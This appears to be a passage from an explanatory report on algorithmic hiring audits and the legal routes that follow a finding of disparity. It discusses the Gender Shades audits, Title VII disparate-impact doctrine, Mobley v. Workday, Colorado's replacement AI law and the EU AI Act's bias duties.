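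Requiring a passing score is a less obvious improvement. Bad results would have consequences, but employers with bad results would have a stronger reason to claim an exemption, and auditors would have a stronger reason to choose favourable data. The city would do better to settle who must publish, and what data they must use, before penalising bad ratios.

Other problems would remain under a better law. Applicants can decline to state their race, and some groups will always be too small for a reliable ratio. Auditors could be more open about these gaps by publishing the range of possible ratios and the selection rate of people who did not answer, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. Even a complete set of ratios cannot show why a tool favours one group or whether it chooses people who can do the job.

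## What happens after an audit finds a disparity

New York's law allows an employer to publish a poor impact ratio and keep using the tool, so any consequence has to come from outside that law. Bad publicity may lead a company to fix its system, the people affected may sue, or a regulator may enforce a different law.

### Publicity and the Gender Shades audits

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (whose product was called Face++) guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Existing test collections showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each portrait by apparent gender and by skin type, on a six-point scale from dermatology,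 and submitted the portraits to the three services in 2017.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same portraits in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. The table gives the share of people whose gender each service got wrong.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
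|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% |

Microsoft's errors on the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the test set fell from about 56 to four. All three companies in the first audit improved most for darker-skinned women, the group it had highlighted. Buolamwini and Gebru had sent the companies their results before publication, much as security researchers report a flaw to a software maker. IBM and Microsoft publicly described their fixes. The audit probably influenced what the companies fixed and when.

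How much of the improvement the audit caused is harder to determine. Face-analysis software was improving quickly at the time, and the companies could have tuned their software to this kind of photograph. Amazon and Kairos are a weak comparison because nobody had tested them in 2017, so their higher error rates in the 2018 follow-up do not show that they had improved less than the other companies. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 60 per cent in 2017, for example, it would have improved by more than Microsoft and still had the highest error rate in 2018.

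Whatever the cause, repeating the audit was worthwhile, because IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own set of similar photographs, roughly a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini found.

Publicity works only if the company cares about it. Amazon disputed the follow-up, arguing that the researchers had tested the wrong feature and an outdated version, and nothing obliged it to do more. It suspended police use of its face recognition software in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Lower error rates also left open whether software should guess people's gender at all, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire that feature. The people the software had misclassified received nothing. In cases like the childhood alert system, where the client keeps the audit private, there is no publicity.

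### What an applicant has to prove in court

The US Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company had not shown that the requirements were related to job performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts. A disparate-impact claim under Title VII has up to three steps: the applicant shows that a practice causes a significant disparity, the employer justifies the practice, and the applicant identifies a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

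In the packing firm example, the tool gives women an impact ratio of 0.75. An audit that reports this figure and covers enough applicants could supply most of the evidence for the first step. The firm might then produce evidence that physical strength, which the tool predicts, makes people better packers. The women could reply by proposing a dexterity test that picks equally good packers and gives a ratio of 0.95. An audit that reports only ratios does not help with the second and third steps, because they depend on how well the tool predicts good work.

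The age claim in *Mobley v. Workday* falls under a different law, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which is easier on employers. An employer can win by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less discriminatory option existed.

### Mobley v. Workday

No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The plaintiffs allege that it disadvantages Black applicants, women, people over forty and people with disabilities, which Workday denies. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday's November 2026 brief lists three disputed features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built these features using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on.

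The complaint also describes a link between Workday's platform and the pymetrics games, which it alleges were trained on data from employers' existing staff. Workday told the court, without offering evidence, that its connector only lets employers reach other companies' AI features. The connector is not among the three features in the November brief, so the pymetrics study may have little bearing on the case.

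Judge Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over forty that they could join the age claim. The standard was low, requiring only substantial allegations that the applicants were in a similar position, and the order's only immediate effect was the notice. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that notice should not be withheld because the alleged discrimination was widespread.

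Lin also wrote that the applicants shared the same central question regardless of how much weight each employer gave the software's recommendations, because all of them allegedly had to compete on an unequal footing. Workday now argues that most of those who joined the case cannot show that its AI features scored them or that they suffered an injury traceable to the company.

The disparity in interviews depends on how recruiters use the ratings. Candidate Skills Match rates applicants as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Suppose it rates 400 of 1,000 older applicants and 500 of 1,000 younger ones as strong or good, an impact ratio of 0.8. If recruiters ignore the ratings and interview 20 per cent of each group, the ratio for interviews is 1. If they interview 30 per cent of those rated strong or good and 5 per cent of the rest, they interview 150 older and 175 younger applicants, a ratio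 of 0.86. The plaintiffs would like the court to focus on the ratings, while Workday would like it to focus on how each employer used them.

Individual stories of rejection can't resolve this. The plaintiffs say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). If every application independently had that chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied for 100 jobs would be rejected every time. But applicants' chances differ greatly, and people with long runs of rejections are the most likely to sue.

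#### Rulings in 2026

The plaintiffs have won most of the legal arguments this year. On 6 March, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled that they can't (HR Dive, 2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Because the courts disagree, the age claim could still fail on a later appeal.

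In March, Lin had also dismissed a disability claim because the plaintiffs had not explained how software could detect a physical disability. Their amended complaint alleges that the software picks up employment gaps and medical leave, which can indicate illnesses such as cancer. On 22 June she let this claim and the claims under California law proceed, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported. Workday had argued that California's law did not protect people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere. Lin answered that the company could be liable because it allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure to add it.

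The plaintiffs asked on 14 September to represent all affected applicants as a class, and Workday filed its opposition on 10 November. In January, Lin said the evidence indicated that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

#### Who can see the evidence

Workday has tested its software for bias, but the plaintiffs suing it are not allowed to see the results. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* describes an order of 29 May in which Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protects the testing data. Workday had told the court that its lawyers selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice, and that it had not given the data to a regulator.

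The plaintiffs argued that Workday had waived this protection by advertising its bias testing in a fact sheet. Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside court was not enough to waive it. Workday can therefore tell the public that its tests confirm the software does not harm protected groups, as its spokesperson did in June, while withholding the tests from people who say the software harmed them. For this reason, Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing. The protection may encourage companies to test more candidly, but it also lets them withhold bad results from the people best placed to use them.

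A company that relied on its tests as a defence in court would usually have to disclose them. This may matter more in California, where regulations in force since October 2025 make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to discrimination claims about automated hiring.

The applicants' records are also hard to get. Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data because Workday has no right to obtain it from them on demand. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday, and Beeler encouraged the parties to find a solution together. She did order Workday to produce its own workforce reports and federal contractor documents, because it uses the same AI tools in its hiring. These documents may show what Workday knew about disparities, but they cover only one of the more than 11,500 organisations that use its software.

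#### A different lawsuit over applicants' files

The plaintiffs in a separate California case do not need to prove a disparity. On 20 January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold AI, which ranks candidates for large employers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). They allege that Eightfold collects data about people from social media and other online sources and sells what amount to secret consumer reports. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which also covers background checks, gives people the right to see and correct such reports.

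The complaint alleges that Eightfold labelled applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any person had read their applications, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It says that it makes software for employers' internal use and that the software analyses information applicants supply themselves, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). If the plaintiffs win, applicants could learn what a vendor holds about them without hiring a statistician, but they would still not know whether the vendor treats one group worse than another.

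### Whether fixing a disparity is itself discrimination

A company that finds a disparity also has to consider the people who benefit from the current system. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, had given firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the lieutenant's exam, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, an impact ratio of 0.54. The city had too few vacancies to promote any Black candidates immediately from either exam. It threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, 17 white and one Hispanic, then sued for disparate treatment.

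The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that an employer may take such a race-based step to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The ratio was not enough, because the city would have been liable only if the exams were unrelated to the job or if it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative. An employer that discards a tool's results because of an impact ratio alone could lose a discrimination suit, as New Haven did.

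Kroll and colleagues read *Ricci* as a warning that the law may prevent an organisation from correcting an algorithm after an audit. Kim replies that this misreads the case, in which a city took promotions away from identifiable people after they had sat the exam. She argues that the law still allows an employer to revise a tool for future applicants. The judgment supports her, since the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

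The packing firm could therefore replace its strength measure with a dexterity measure before the next round of applications. It could not lower the cut-off for women, because Title VII has prohibited adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex since 1991. It is less clear whether a developer may use applicants' race during training to push the impact ratio towards 1 if the finished tool never receives anyone's race. Kim's argument supports allowing this because no identifiable person loses a result already earned, but a court could see it as a decision based on race.

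Employers have also lost some protection when they act on their own audits. In 1979 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) issued guidelines that shielded employers who examined their workforce, found a problem and adopted a reasonable affirmative action plan to correct it. The commission rescinded them on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. According to FindLaw, former labour officials, including five former commissioners, responded that the Supreme Court has never overturned its decisions allowing such plans, and that employers who adopt one now face more legal risk.

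### The federal government's retreat

Until 2025 the federal government supported Mobley. The EEOC opposed Workday's motion to dismiss his case, citing its own guidance on assessing adverse impact from hiring software. It later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give such cases low priority. *Trump's Executive Order*, by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which opposes the policy, adds that the order pushed agencies to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift earlier settlements won on this theory. In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close the remaining complaints that rested only on disparate impact,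 leaving the people who filed them to sue for themselves.

The government's main reason is constitutional. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes disparate impact as a theory that treats different outcomes between groups as a sign of unlawful discrimination, even without intent. It argues that the theory violates the guarantee of equal treatment by forcing organisations to rebalance outcomes by race. Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025) quotes the order's statement that businesses must engage in "racial balancing" to avoid "potentially crippling legal liability".

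Critics reply that a difference in outcomes does not establish liability. Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* points out that an employer is not liable if business necessity justifies the practice. In a January letter to the head of the EEOC, the Democratic congressman Bobby Scott (2026) wrote that Congress explicitly prohibited disparate-impact discrimination in 1991 and that the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld the analysis.

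The critics are right about the statute, but the Supreme Court hasn't settled whether disparate impact law is consistent with equal protection. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Ricci* that it would eventually have to. The concern about balancing also has some basis in how companies behave, since an employer can avoid scrutiny more cheaply by adjusting its ratio than by proving that its tool works. The business necessity defence reduces the pressure to adjust the ratio but doesn't remove it, because proving the defence costs money.

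The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion, which found the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule unconstitutional, would also change the second step of a claim. Under the opinion, agencies should read business necessity more broadly, according to Employment Law Worldview. The packing firm might then justify its strength measure with weaker evidence. The opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind the courts. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce Title VII, as Ogletree Deakins notes. Ogletree Deakins adds that rescinding the guidelines would also remove a safe harbour for employers that have validated their selection methods.

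Future plaintiffs may find less evidence, because the EEOC has proposed ending annual workforce reports, apparently the same ones that Beeler ordered Workday to produce. The law firm Seyfarth calls the reports the federal government's most comprehensive source of demographic information on US workforces.

### Colorado replaces a duty of care with individual rights

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad US state law on discrimination by AI systems. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It also required deployers to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact, including its risk of discrimination, at least once a year. The state postponed the law to June 2026 and then replaced it before it took effect.

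In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump claimed that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The department objected, among other things, that the law exempted the use of AI to increase diversity. Colorado replaced the law before the court ruled on these arguments.

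The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of reasonable care and the compulsory impact assessments. Instead, it requires deployers to tell people when automated technology plays a part in an important decision, and gives people rights to information, correction of their data and human review. Colorado's existing laws against discrimination still apply. But the new law doesn't require anyone to look for a disparity in advance, so it requires less auditing than New York City does.

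The state's Department of Law published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026. Crenshaw (2026) responded for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members would bear the cost of the rules. His objections help to show what the drafts would require:

- **Coverage.** The law applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The draft presumes this if the output concerns the person, the decision-maker looked at it and the decision is consistent with it. An employer can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that a reviewer independently examined substantial information.
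- **Access.** An applicant who asks must receive the system's final score, rank or recommendation.
- **Sources.** The deployer must name the sources of the personal data used, including particular data brokers, schools and employers.
- **Correction.** Applicants can have factual data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores.
- **Human review.** The law requires a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. Crenshaw says that the draft rules add more detailed requirements.

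Crenshaw argues that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it also applies when a recruiter independently reaches the same conclusion as the software. This is a fair point, but the employer has the records needed to rebut the presumption, and the applicant usually does not. The draft would also cover more tools than New York's law, because a score that carries no more weight than an employer's other criteria could still count as more than a trivial factor.

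The right to see one's score could be the most useful part of the rules. In a case like Mobley's, an applicant with a copy of the score could prove at once that the software had assessed them. Crenshaw wants the state to remove this requirement because people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. This concern is reasonable for fraud detection but weaker for a hiring tool that reports only a few broad categories.

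An older applicant rated "low" can't tell from one score whether the tool generally rates older people low. Applicants could pool their scores, as Facebook users did when they used a browser extension to pool the advertisements they saw, but volunteers would not be a random sample.

Enforcement will probably be light at first. The attorney general has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. Crenshaw wants at least twelve months between the final rules and any obligation to follow them, a grace period or staged deadlines, because a policy statement does not bind later enforcement decisions.

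### The European Union's duties on bias

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 puts most of the work on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and sells it under its own name. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. Providers of such systems must:

- examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them
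- use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used
- limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become training data for later versions
- tell deployers, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups

EU privacy law restricts the collection of data on race or disability. The Act lets providers use such data to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards, if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate. In the simulation by Zaccour and colleagues, synthetic records hid racial disparities, which should help providers argue that synthetic data is inadequate.

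The Act does not specify how large a disparity is too large, or which measure to use. European standards bodies are writing a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283. If the EU formally adopts it, a provider that follows it will be presumed to have met the duties it covers. If the standard only requires providers to "consider" differences between groups, they could comply with very little testing, as the forensic laboratories did with their DNA standard.

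The EU postponed the duties on hiring systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the standards were late. Systems on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their providers significantly change the design, though public authorities' systems must comply by 2030. A vendor could therefore gain from releasing a tool early and leaving its design unchanged, even if it has a known bias.

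Providers of hiring software will usually assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor. Employers must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score people's credit, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Ordinary private employers do not have to do this for hiring tools.

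The EU AI Act gives regulators access that most auditors lack. Regulators can demand a provider's documentation and training data and, if other checks prove insufficient, the source code. Public bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain the documentation and ask for technical tests. A breach of the duties for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

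### Who must act, and what an injured person can get

| Route | Who must act | Who can see the evidence | What an injured person can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Nobody | Anyone, if the auditor publishes it | Nothing directly |
| US disparate impact lawsuit | The employer, and a vendor that counts as its agent | The parties, as far as the court orders disclosure | Lost pay, a job or a court order to change the practice |
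| Colorado, from January 2027 | Mainly the deployer | The applicant (for their own data and, under the draft rules, their own score) and the attorney general | Information, correction and human review |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Mainly the provider | Regulators and public equality bodies | An explanation of the decision and a right to complain to a regulator |

A US lawsuit is the only one of these routes that offers an injured person money, and it also requires the most proof. Even an applicant who wins may get less than people expect, because Title VII does not allow damages for distress or punitive damages in disparate impact cases. The main financial remedy is lost pay. If a hundred people were wrongly screened out of a single vacancy, only one would have got the job, so a court would have to decide how to divide one person's lost wages among them.

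In Colorado, human review could help an individual quickly if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the software. The doctors who used the health algorithm rarely corrected its racial bias, so a right to review doesn't guarantee a fairer decision. A successful review also doesn't change the tool for the next applicant.

A European applicant who wants compensation has to sue under national equality law. Evidence of a disparity can shift the burden of proof to the other side, as in the Dutch case over Facebook's job advertisements. The provider's records of its own bias checks would be valuable evidence, but the AI Act gives the applicant no right to see them. An equality body can request them, so applicants may depend on how willing their national body is to investigate.
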